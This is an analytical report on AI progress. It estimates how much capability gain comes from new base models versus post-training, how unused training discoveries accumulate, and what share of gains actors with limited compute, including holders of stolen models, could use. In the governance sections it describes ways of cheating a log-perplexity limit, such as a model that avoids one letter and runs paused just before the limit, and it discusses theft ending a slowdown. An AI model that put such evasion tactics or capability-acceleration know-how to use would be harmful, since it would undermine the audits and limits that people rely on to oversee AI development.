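| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. OpenAI (2025) said that for o3 it had increased reinforcement learning compute by another factor of ten and still saw clear gains. The company hasn't said which base model o3 uses. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes most of the company's models as modifications of one another, though outsiders have to guess how they are related. The nearly equal losses would be expected if GPT-4o, o1 and o3 share a base, but different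 bases could also have similar losses.

Kaplan concludes that log-perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) quotes Kaplan as writing that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". In other words, a model with a very low loss will be at least fairly capable, but a model with a higher loss might be just as capable after enough reinforcement learning.

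GPT-5 is a larger-scale example of the same thing. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that it had taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, even counting post-training, yet GPT-5 was clearly the better model. Epoch AI's explanation was that extra compute had become much more useful for reinforcement learning than for more pretraining. It expected this to be temporary and thought training compute would probably rise again with GPT-6, which it did.

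DeepSeek discloses more about its base models. It trained its reasoning model R1 from V3, a base model it had released the month before. Reinforcement learning alone raised the base model's score on the 2024 AIME from about 16% to over 70%. DeepSeek also attributes most of V3.2's improvement in reasoning to more reinforcement learning on the same base, as described earlier. So at least one developer has made large gains without a new pretraining run.

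### Roughly half, with caveats

The table gives a first estimate of how the gains divide. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, the index rose by 49.4 points, and 22 of them, or 45%, came while log-perplexity stayed almost the same. The remaining 55% came with a better base model, although post-training also improved in that time and must account for some of that gain.

Ivanov's estimate for open models is similar. He fitted a formula of this kind to the 19 models:

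capability score = a − b × (log-perplexity of the base) + c × (release date)

The last term measures how much better a later model does than an earlier one whose base model predicted text equally well (that is, had the same log-perplexity). It was 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so progress at a fixed log-perplexity was 52% as fast as total progress, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

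Anthropic's score rose by 9.5 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. Almost half of that, 4.7 points, came with Fable 5.1, when the loss fell by only 0.002. This suggests that better post-training continued to produce gains after the first generation of reasoning models.

We don't put much weight on the agreement between these figures. Points on the index don't measure equal amounts of progress, and one near the top may be harder to gain than one near the bottom. Ivanov is unsure whether his result holds for the leading closed models. Some open models probably also improved by learning from the outputs of stronger ones, which an actor that already has one of the strongest models can't do.

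A new base model can also have about the same log-perplexity as the old one. For example, a developer might use a better recipe to train a smaller model that predicts equally well, then use the saved compute for more reinforcement learning. All three estimates would count that as progress on a fixed base, even though it needed a new pretraining run. A compute-poor actor's true share could therefore be below half.

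### Why the two kinds of gain don't simply add

Even with perfect data, we couldn't always say how much of an improvement came from the base. With ordinary post-training, GPT-4o scored 127 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, so the better base was worth 10 points. Heavy reinforcement learning was worth 22 points, taking a base like GPT-4o's to 149. OpenAI hasn't published a score for GPT-4.5's base with o3's training. If the gains simply added, it would be

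127 + 10 + 22 = 159

Suppose the score would in fact be 169, because reinforcement learning works better on a stronger base. The total improvement over GPT-4o is then 42 points. If we count the new base first, it contributes 10 points and reinforcement learning contributes 32. If we count reinforcement learning first, it contributes 22 and the new base contributes 20. The base's share is therefore 24% or 48% depending on the order, and we can't determine from the models which order is right.

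Evidence is mixed on whether gains from better base models and gains from post-training reinforce each other. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning helped its smallest models very little but helped the larger ones a great deal, which suggests that they do. But when Akter and colleagues compared base models with and without early reasoning data, the gap was 21 points before reinforcement learning and 19 after it, so the gains in that experiment were roughly additive. GPT-5.5 is an imperfect substitute for the missing score because, although its log-perplexity was close to GPT-4.5's, it also benefited from a year or more of improvements in post-training methods.

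The timing of progress is hard to fit to any simple division. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running series of forum comments, observes that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while its log-perplexity was flat. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that each company sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. In 2026, OpenAI's log-perplexity began falling several times faster, but Techkoll reports that METR found no matching change in the trend of two capability indices.

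In a research note from December 2026, METR staff hypothesize that OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from models making better use of longer answers in 2024 and 2025, and more from better base models in 2026, so that overall progress stayed steady. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they finish, and a model that gets better at this can score higher with the same base.

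If they are right, total progress stayed on trend in 2026 only because new bases made up for slower gains elsewhere, and an actor with a fixed base would fall below the trend. Alternatively, OpenAI may not have finished post-training its new bases, in which case someone who obtained one could still improve it a lot with little effort.

Longer answers also complicate the comparison. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists three changes that came within a few months of each other: more reinforcement learning, reasoning tokens and more compute for running models. Around then, progress sped up on three of Epoch AI's four measures of capability, but not on the fourth, which is based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Part of the progress may therefore depend on letting models work longer and use tools, which an actor with little compute can do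 to some extent.

Davidson notes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed while growth in its training compute did not. This is evidence that more research can speed up progress without faster growth in compute. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from new base models, because Anthropic could use its discoveries in new pretraining runs as well as in post-training.

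### Are today's base models good enough?

Pachocki and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, emphasise different parts of this evidence. Pachocki thinks that the many methods developers now use are "mostly *harnessing*" the intelligence that pretraining produces. According to overfeed.news, he says that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose log-perplexity was about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He therefore wants labs to consider common limits based partly on log-perplexity.

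Raschka divides the work in a similar way. Pretraining gives a model its knowledge, post-training makes that knowledge accessible, and the software around the model helps apply it to a task. On this view, an actor could keep improving post-training and the software for a while but would eventually exhaust the base model's knowledge.

OpenAI also found that letting a model reason before each prediction doesn't lower its log-perplexity. Pachocki's supporters can take this as a sign that a better base provides something that more thinking can't replace, and Kaplan's supporters can take it as a sign that log-perplexity is a poor measure of reasoning, since reasoning plainly helps on difficult problems. We find the second reading more convincing because most tokens of ordinary code are either easy to guess or depend on the programmer's arbitrary choices, and thinking longer wouldn't help much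 with either.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that existing base models are good enough that post-training alone might turn one into a superhuman AI researcher relatively efficiently. They think this researcher could then most likely build smarter systems even under a limit on log-perplexity, but they say it is unclear how far post-training can go without better base models.

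Both views can be true, since pretraining may supply most of a model's intelligence and a 2026 base model may still contain enough unused ability to do excellent research. The disagreement is about how much unused ability is left. OpenAI's record from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 is the best evidence we have for the AI Futures Project's view, because the company made nearly three years of progress with only small changes in log-perplexity. But that period included the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning for reasoning, and a 2026 frontier model has already had a lot of that training. Someone starting from such a model would need to find another improvement of that size to make similar progress.

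We tentatively think that current base models would support substantial further progress in AI research. Research on kernels, settings and post-training methods produces results that a program can check, and reinforcement learning tends to work well on such tasks. We are much less sure that post-training could teach a model to choose good research directions, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was right.

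An actor with little compute would also need enough for post-training. In 2023, Davidson and his co-authors described fine-tuning as taking less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, but DeepSeek later used more than 10% to post-train V3.2. On 1,000 Blackwell-class chips, post-training with a tenth of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take about four months, and with a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's, about three and a half years. Reinforcement learning would probably take longer still, because the chips spend much of their time generating text one token at a time.

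## What becomes of discoveries that cannot be used at once

An actor with no pretraining budget may still make discoveries about pretraining. Its automated researchers may come across them while looking for something else, or it may seek them out because it expects to get more chips later. This creates an algorithmic overhang, a stock of discoveries that nobody has yet used to train a model. The holder can wait until it has enough compute to use them, or sell them to someone who already does. The discoveries may also leak, and they lose value as other people find the same things or something better.

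### Waiting, selling and leaking

Even well-equipped labs can take years to adopt a discovery. DeepSeek adopted the Muon optimizer only with V4 in 2026, about two years after Jordan and colleagues published it. A developer that has just finished a pretraining run has little use for a new optimizer until its next run.

Discoveries waiting for a new pretraining run usually produce a smaller gain together than the sum of their separate gains. The innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave 3.0 doublings of efficiency together, although their separate gains added up to 4.4. A developer that tests each discovery against its old recipe and adds up the results could therefore overestimate the combined gain, and it can't measure the error at full scale until it does a large run.

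Selling a discovery could put it to use sooner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define "transferability" as how easily an insight carries over to other model families, hardware or tasks. Muon is highly transferable because it works on image generators as well as language models, while a kernel written for one chip is not. The buyer may also gain far more than the seller could. In Davidson's made-up example, the same design would save a small developer 9% of its compute and a large one 75%.

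A training recipe is hard to sell because a buyer can't judge it without learning what it is, and then has no need to pay for it. The seller could demonstrate a small model trained with the recipe, but small models are weak evidence about large ones. The best customers are also the most likely to have made the discovery already. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that more compute means more automated researchers and more experiments running in parallel. A seller with little compute would be selling to labs that have many more automated researchers than it does.

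Selling the discovery for money or chip time might eventually let the seller do a pretraining run. A copy of the buyer's next model would be better, because the seller would benefit from its own discovery without pretraining anything. We doubt many labs would agree to that, especially with a seller whose current model is stolen.

A leaked discovery can reach people able to use it, but the original holder gets nothing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. The idea behind the transformer takes only a few sentences to explain. A large training pipeline is harder to pass on because it may consist of tens of thousands of lines of code.

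### How long a recipe keeps its value

A discovery can lose its value because something better replaces it or because someone else finds it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. An actor waiting for chips so it can improve its own model only needs the discovery to stay relevant, while a seller also needs it to stay secret.

We know of no study that measures how long training recipes stay secret, so we rely on a few cases with known dates. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how to train one. DeepSeek published a working method four months later, in January 2025. OpenAI must have had its method for some time before the release, so the secret lasted longer than four months. The secret was also unusually hard to keep, because anyone using o1 could see that the model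 reasoned at length before answering.

Other discoveries lost value because better ones followed. The 2020 scaling law guided labs for about two years before Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it. FlashAttention-4 lost its lead over Nvidia's library on some tasks the same year it came out. The transformer, by contrast, has stayed useful since 2017, although Google gave up any exclusive advantage by publishing it.

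These cases probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because we can date a secret only once it has come out, and the list leaves out those still hidden. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on Anthropic's research because publishing it might speed up other developers, so the company evidently thinks some of its methods are still worth hiding.

We can also estimate how quickly general progress would catch up with a secret:

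years until matched = log(gain from the secret) / log(yearly gain by everyone else)

The answer depends heavily on which estimate of progress we use. The slowest estimate in the table is a gain of about 1.24 times a year, based on the 3.7-fold gain over six years in Patel and Han's comparison of open model recipes.

| Progress by everyone else | Time to match a twofold gain | Time to match a tenfold gain |
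|---|---|---|
| 1.24 times a year (public model recipes, small scale) | 3.2 years | 10.6 years |
| 3 times a year (the estimate in RAND's report) | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |
| 10 times a year (Epoch AI's best guess, with post-training) | 3.6 months | 1 year |

A discovery can still be useful after other advances have matched its gains. For example, a developer can use a secret optimizer in the same run as a better data mixture that others discovered. The table fits best where the new discovery replaces the old one, as one attention design replaces another.

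The risk of rediscovery limits how large a stock of secrets can grow. Suppose an actor makes discoveries worth d doublings a year, and other people independently find a constant share λ of its remaining secrets each year. The secret stock S then follows

dS/dt = d − λS

This equation has the same form as the one for machines in Greenwood and Jovanovic, with rediscovery in place of wear. The stock levels off at d/λ. To use invented rates, if the actor finds two doublings a year and half its secrets come out within a year, λ is about 0.69 and the stock levels off at 2.9 doublings. If half come out within three months, it levels off at 0.7 doublings. The equation shows why hoarding has diminishing returns. In the first case, the actor would reach seven eighths of the maximum in three years, and seven more years would add less than half a doubling.

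The actor could still use its old discoveries in a later run after others have found them too. But it would then be catching up, and copying a newer public recipe might be cheaper.

### Building up a stock by choice

A rich lab can accumulate unused discoveries too, if it agrees not to train better base models. Pachocki proposed a similar agreement in November 2026, under which developers would adopt common limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow, each with its own condition.

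Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so log-perplexity can serve as a shared measure no matter how much of the development AI does. Under a limit on training compute, a lab could use every recipe discovery to get a better model from the same number of operations, but under a limit on log-perplexity it couldn't use them to make a base model that predicts text better than the limit allows.

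Under the limit, a lab could still use these discoveries to save compute. If it finds a recipe with a compute-equivalent gain of 4, it can train a base model that just meets the limit with a quarter of the compute and use the rest for reinforcement learning. It could also train a smaller model with the same log-perplexity, which would take less compute to run. The limit would therefore slow progress less than it seems. Ivanov estimates that it could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if results from open models carry over to the leading closed ones. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes Anthropic's related worry that labs would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

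Measurement is another difficulty. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their log-perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage with the same total error of 120, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 160, they score 0.92 and 0.75 per token. Labs could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead, and several OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for it would not be hard.

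Deliberate cheating would be harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would be almost as capable as before, but its log-perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would easily catch that trick but might miss subtler ones, so they would need to inspect the training data and programs, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities.

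### Theft and sudden catch-up

Larsen and colleagues' most relevant objection is that labs would keep looking for better recipes while the limit was in force. Someone could steal the unused discoveries and get ahead. If the labs relaxed the limit, or one of them broke it, very fast progress might then bring capabilities close to where they would have been without it. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, makes the same objection and expects that a large theft by China would probably end the slowdown suddenly.

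The theft would matter most if the thief could pretrain. Parrack puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one and considers it more important than a few months' lead in research. If American labs left discoveries worth a factor of nine unused and Chinese labs applied them, the two sides would have about the same effective compute. The stolen discoveries might be worth somewhat less in smaller runs, but China isn't compute-poor in our sense. An actor with 1,000 chips would find most of the stolen discoveries as hard to use as its own.

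A sudden catch-up could be large. After a year under a limit, the unused improvement would exceed the whole drop in log-perplexity from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra if OpenAI's pretraining progress continued at the recent pace that Cotra and colleagues found. Some of that improvement would depend on extra chips, which would also be unused until then. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

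Catching up would take time, because a frontier pretraining run takes months and the new recipes might not work well together at first. A lab could shorten the wait by stopping a run just before the limit and resuming it later, so an outside auditor would want to know about unfinished runs as well as finished models.

### Limiting the research as well

Larsen and colleagues suggest limiting research on pretraining methods as well as frontier pretraining runs, so that fewer discoveries pile up. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, had made a related point in *How to pace the US frontier*, which argues that if American labs slowed down, they would have worse algorithms for Chinese companies to steal.

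In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a detailed way to slow AI research. AI companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. The companies would then cap the share of compute that goes to making AI more capable. The cap covers training, experiments on algorithms and data, and the compute used to run AI researchers. In their example, a company cuts this share from 64% to 19% and shifts most of the difference to serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving AI) by a year.

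A cap on research compute would do less to limit small discoveries. About half of the pretraining innovations on Barnett's list would have needed no more than eight H100 chips, and 15% of OpenAI's hardware, as estimated by Epoch AI, would be enough to run more than 30,000 such projects at once. The cap would mainly limit large experiments and the number of automated researchers. If large experiments are usually needed to show that an idea works, these limits might be enough to considerably slow the growth of the stock of unused discoveries.

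Moving compute away from research creates a different overhang, as Larsen and colleagues acknowledge, because the company could later move the chips back. We think this kind is less dangerous because nobody can copy 100,000 chips the way they can copy a training recipe.

Companies could still accumulate some advances during a complete pause on training. *How to pace the US frontier* considers making companies use all their compute to serve customers. They might generate training data in advance, and their engineers could still find ways to run models more cheaply.

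### Is a delay worthwhile if catch-up follows?

Larsen and colleagues have objections to Pachocki's proposal and prefer other ways of slowing down, but they support it. They argue that an overhang makes a delay harmful only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. Some safety work takes a certain amount of calendar time however many researchers do it, and a delay provides that time.

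A simple example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose capability normally rises by one point a month and becomes dangerous at 10 points. Labs stop at 4 points for a year, then gain three points a month until they are back on the old trend.

| | No limit | One-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 4 points | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| Starts rising again | No stop | Month 16 |
| Reaches 10 points | Month 10 | Month 18 |

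The limit postpones the dangerous level by eight months. Society gets 12 extra months with the weaker systems but loses four of the six months it would have had with systems between 4 and 10 points. The delay is worthwhile if a month at the higher levels is worth less than three months at the limit.

It might well be worth more than that. *How to pace the US frontier* argues that time late in an intelligence explosion is the most valuable, because the risk is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is sceptical of pauses for a related reason, because stopping and later resuming in a worse position looks like a blunder. Leicht is more open to pacing, or adjusting the speed of progress as conditions change. Pachocki's successive limits could work that way if labs raised them in small steps, since each step would release only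 some of the unused discoveries. We find the case for delay fairly strong when there is a plan for using the time gained and for lifting the limit gradually, and much weaker when there is neither.

### Unable or unwilling

A lab that chooses not to pretrain keeps a team and chips that could start a run as soon as its policy changes. An actor with little compute has to buy or rent the chips first, and its discoveries lose value in the meantime. The lab can also test discoveries in fairly large runs that stay within the limit, so it has a much better idea of which will work.

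A lab that expects the limit to rise has reason to keep studying pretraining, because whoever has the best unused recipes will gain the most when it does. An actor that expects never to pretrain a large model has reason to direct its automated researchers to kernels, post-training and retrofits instead. We therefore expect the largest overhangs to build up in rich labs under a temporary limit.

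## Estimating the unused share for actors with different compute

The argument's third premise is that the actor can't run, buy or borrow a large enough pretraining run in time. Whether this is true depends on how much compute the actor has, so we can replace the yes-or-no premise with a fraction:

unused share = (gains that cost more to apply than the actor's budget) / (all gains)

An actor's unused share is the part of the total gain that it lacks the compute to use, and the rest is its usable share. We measure gains in doublings of efficiency, and compute requirements and budgets in FLOP. Suppose researchers find a kernel worth half a doubling that needs no compute to apply, an attention conversion worth another half that needs 10²³ FLOP, and an architecture worth one doubling that needs a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP. An actor with 10²⁴ FLOP can use the first two but not the architecture,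 so its unused share is 50%. If a retrofit captures only part of a discovery's gain, we count that part separately, with the retrofit's compute requirement.

### Four budgets

A training run by SK Telecom, a Korean phone company, is a convenient reference point. According to its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the company planned to train a model with 33 billion active parameters in about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. Pretraining on 8.2 trillion tokens took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the run kept to the plan, each chip did about 5.2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 23% of its maximum.

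We assume that each actor has 100 days and uses half of its chip time for training, since its automated researchers need the other half. At SK Telecom's speed, a small group with four eight-chip servers has about 7 × 10²² FLOP for training, and a firm with 1,000 chips has 2.3 × 10²⁴. At 40% of the maximum speed, both would have about 1.7 times as much.

For a state or laboratory under export limits, we assume 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that such a cluster could do a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 49 days (range 33 to 146 days), so half of 100 days is enough for about one such run. A state might have more compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia with Ascend chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. Using Cunningham's assumptions about efficiency and lost time,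 we estimate that this site could do 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in half of the same 100 days.

A near-frontier rival has far more compute. Epoch AI estimates that five leading labs each used the equivalent of 0.6 to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with SpaceXAI at the bottom of that range. Running half of SpaceXAI's chips for 100 days at 40% of maximum speed would provide about 10²⁷ FLOP. A lab with customers would struggle to free up that much. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between serving users and research and development, and it used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments instead of final training runs.

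Export limits reduce an actor's ability to pretrain more than its ability to do research. Cunningham estimates that one of Nvidia's GB300 chips matches three to five of Huawei's Ascend chips at running models but eight to ten at frontier training. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put the company's share of Huawei chips at roughly 16,000. These could run as many automated researchers as about 4,000 GB300s but would match only 1,600 to 2,000 in pretraining.

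### What compute-limited developers have pretrained

These budgets are enough to train quite capable models. The table estimates the training compute of recent open models at 6 operations per active parameter per token, and shows how long each run would take on 1,000 B200s at SK Telecom's speed.

| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | FLOP | Time on 1,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
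| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 0.9 billion | 5 trillion | 2.7 × 10²² | 14 hours |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 8.6 billion | 10.5 trillion | 5.4 × 10²³ | 12 days |
| Motif 3 | 13.2 billion | 12.5 trillion | 9.9 × 10²³ | 22 days |
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 36 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 55 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 7 months |
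| LongCat 2.0 | about 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 17 months |

The small group could pretrain the smallest of these, from *K2-Horizon* (2026), in under three weeks if it used all 32 chips. The firm could pretrain the Japanese model in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) or the Korean one in *Motif 3* (2026) and still have time left for research. Cunningham estimated the figures for Kimi K3 and for LongCat, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives K3's size from its published configuration, but Moonshot, which made K3, hasn't disclosed how much text it was trained on.

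Meituan trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, so export limits don't prevent runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. Cunningham finds the account plausible but ranks the model below the frontier, and notes that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to save their Nvidia chips for their most important training. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that V4-Pro trails the best closed models by about three to six months on reasoning tests. That lag is short for a run about a hundredth the size of GPT-6 Astra's, though Astra came out later and may be further ahead.

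Developers with limited compute also start new base models less often. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that V4 was DeepSeek's first new architecture since V3, about 16 months earlier. In between, the company kept building on V3, and it is now doing the same with V4. In July 2026 it released a new version of V4-Flash with the same architecture and size but more post-training. According to DeepSeek, this version clearly beat the April preview of V4-Pro on several agent and coding tests, although V4-Pro used almost four times as much pretraining compute. On those tests, three months of post-training therefore helped more than about two doublings of pretraining compute. V4-Pro could presumably gain from similar post-training.

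Some firms build on an existing model instead of pretraining one from scratch, as we would expect a well-run actor with little compute to do. For its coding model Composer 2, the software company Cursor took Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, continued its pretraining on text that was mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model's loss on Cursor's own code fell steadily throughout the continued pretraining.

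### Illustrative shares

To calculate the shares, we assume the actor has a model with a trillion active parameters that took 10²⁷ FLOP to pretrain. Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives similar estimates for the largest models of 2026, at 1.3 trillion active parameters and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Labs haven't confirmed these sizes.

The compute estimates below are based on jobs developers have run on other models. The light fine-tuning uses DeepSeek's 800,000 worked answers, and the attention conversion and mid-training use as many tokens as GLM-5's developers used. We assume a large reinforcement-learning run takes a tenth of the pretraining compute. A very large model might need more tokens for each job.

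The gains are invented, except that the last row is roughly based on past progress. About half of recent gains came with better base models, so the middle mix assigns half of its ten doublings to discoveries that need a new base model. The other mixes assign 30% and 70% to these discoveries. The 30% figure is close to the share of public results from automated researchers that normally need a new pretraining run, which is three in nine.

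| Kind of discovery | Cost to apply (FLOP) | Few need a new base | Middle | Most need a new base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools, kernels | Almost none | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Light fine-tuning | 4 × 10²² | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Attention conversion | 1.4 × 10²³ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mid-training on better data | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Large reinforcement-learning run | 10²⁶ | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| New base model | 10²⁷ | 3 | 5 | 7 |

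In the middle mix, the firm can afford the first three kinds, which are worth 3 doublings. The other 7 doublings cost more than its budget, so its unused share is 70%. The same calculation for the other actors gives these illustrative shares:

| Actor | Training budget (FLOP) | Unused share: few need a new base | Middle | Most need a new base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group, 32 chips | 0.7–1.2 × 10²³ | 65% | 75% | 85% |
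| Firm, 1,000 chips | 2.3–3.9 × 10²⁴ | 55% | 70% | 80% |
| State or lab, 50,000 Ascends or more | 0.8–8 × 10²⁵ | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Near-frontier rival | About 10²⁷ | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The most important input is the share of gains that need a new base model. Varying it moves the firm's unused share between 55% and 80%, while ten times the budget, roughly the difference between the firm and the state, lowers the unused share by only 5 to 10 points. So below the frontier, extra chips mostly help an actor find and test more discoveries. They do little to raise the share it can use until it has enough to train a new base model.

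The sudden fall to zero results partly from the formula, which counts each kind of gain as either usable or unusable. A rival with half the assumed budget would fail the test for new base models, but it could train one over 200 days. The firm fails the test for mid-training but could train on about 380 billion tokens instead of 1.5 trillion and get some of the benefit. At the bottom of its range, the state would need about ten extra days for the full mid-training.

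The estimate of the small group's share may be too optimistic because the group could run out of memory before it runs out of compute. Nesov estimates that the largest models have 10 trillion total parameters, which take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each. Thirty-two Blackwell chips have about 6 terabytes of memory. The group could barely load the model, and fine-tuning it would require more memory or a lot of slow swapping.

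Actors can also rent chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that five of the best-resourced labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. At about $3 an hour for an H100, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost around $21 million, which many firms could afford. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost around $2.1 billion and need about 300,000 chips for 100 days. Few cloud companies could supply that many chips, let alone to a customer with a stolen model.

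### A moving line

So far we have treated the cost of a new base model as fixed, but recipe discoveries reduce it. If the old recipe took 10²⁷ FLOP and a new one is 100 times as efficient, an actor with 10²⁵ FLOP can train an equally good model. The waiting time is

years = log(original compute / budget) / log(yearly gain in efficiency)

A hundredfold gain in efficiency takes log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years, if efficiency triples each year, which is close to the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated. It takes 6.2 years at the 2.1-fold annual gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct for 2012 to 2023, and 2 years at tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess for all software progress. If automated researchers doubled efficiency every month, it would take under 7 months, but that rate is hypothetical and, at 4,096-fold a year, far above anything measured.

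| Budget for the run | Gain needed | At 2.1-fold a year | At 3-fold a year | At 10-fold a year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10²² (small group) | 14,000-fold | 12.9 years | 8.7 years | 4.2 years | 14 months |
| 2.3 × 10²⁴ (firm) | 430-fold | 8.2 years | 5.5 years | 2.6 years | 9 months |
| 10²⁵ | 100-fold | 6.2 years | 4.2 years | 2 years | Under 7 months |
| 2.4 × 10²⁵ (state or lab) | 42-fold | 5 years | 3.4 years | 1.6 years | 5 months |

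The wait is shorter if the model was trained with less compute, as most Claude models released in 2026 were. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the state would need only a fourfold gain, which would take 16 months at threefold a year and about 7 months at tenfold.

SK Telecom's newer model, A.X K2, outperformed its predecessor, A.X K1, on some benchmarks by over 30 percentage points despite using less pretraining compute. The two models have the same number of active parameters, but A.X K2 trained on about a fifth fewer tokens. The company had collected 16.2 trillion tokens but couldn't train on them all within its budget, so it selected the most useful half. Better post-training may explain part of the improvement.

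An actor that only just reaches the line gets a second model about as good as the one it already has. Suppose its recipe discoveries are worth R doublings and its budget is G doublings smaller than that of the original run. A new base model would then be R − G doublings better than the old one, or worse if G is larger. For the state, G is log₂ 42, or 5.4. In the middle mix, its 5 doublings of recipe discoveries aren't quite enough to match the old model, so all 5 go unused. If its researchers eventually made twice as many discoveries of every kind, it would have 10 doublings of recipe discoveries and could benefit from 4.6 of them.

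The amount an actor loses for lack of pretraining therefore can't exceed its shortage of compute, measured in doublings, so the unused share shrinks as discoveries accumulate. The shares in the table apply to an early stage, and an actor with extremely productive researchers would have a smaller unused share than the table shows.

### Why the wait could be longer

The waiting times assume that efficiency gains are as large at the actor's scale as at the frontier. But some gains shrink in smaller runs, as the comparison of transformers and LSTMs showed. If all progress behaved like the switch to the transformer, a recipe equivalent to 100 times the compute at 10²⁷ FLOP would be equivalent to only about 17 times at 10²⁵. The missing factor of 6 would add 1.6 years to the wait if efficiency tripled each year. This is pessimistic because many improvements help by a similar factor at every size.

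Automated researchers also need a lot of compute. A commenter under Nesov's post calculates from Anthropic's reported costs that one automated researcher processed at most about a million tokens an hour. For a model with a trillion active parameters, that takes 2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, about what one B200 does at SK Telecom's training speed. Half of SK Telecom's chips would therefore run about 500 automated researchers, compared with Anthropic's roughly 30,000. The true number could be several times higher or lower, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, but software can avoid reprocessing text that an agent has already read.

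An actor that moves chips from research to training gets a larger run but makes discoveries more slowly. Doubling the training budget shortens the wait by about 7.6 months at a threefold yearly gain, but only if the gains continue at the same rate. That rate might hold if most of the gains come from other people's published work. If the actor depends on its own researchers, it could easily lose more time by taking their chips than it saves with the larger run.

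Experiments also need compute. Cunningham thinks the final run may use a fifth or less of a development programme's compute. A fifth of a year's compute is 73 days of the entire cluster, somewhat more than the 50 days we assumed. Our budgets are therefore reasonable for one run a year but not for one every 100 days.

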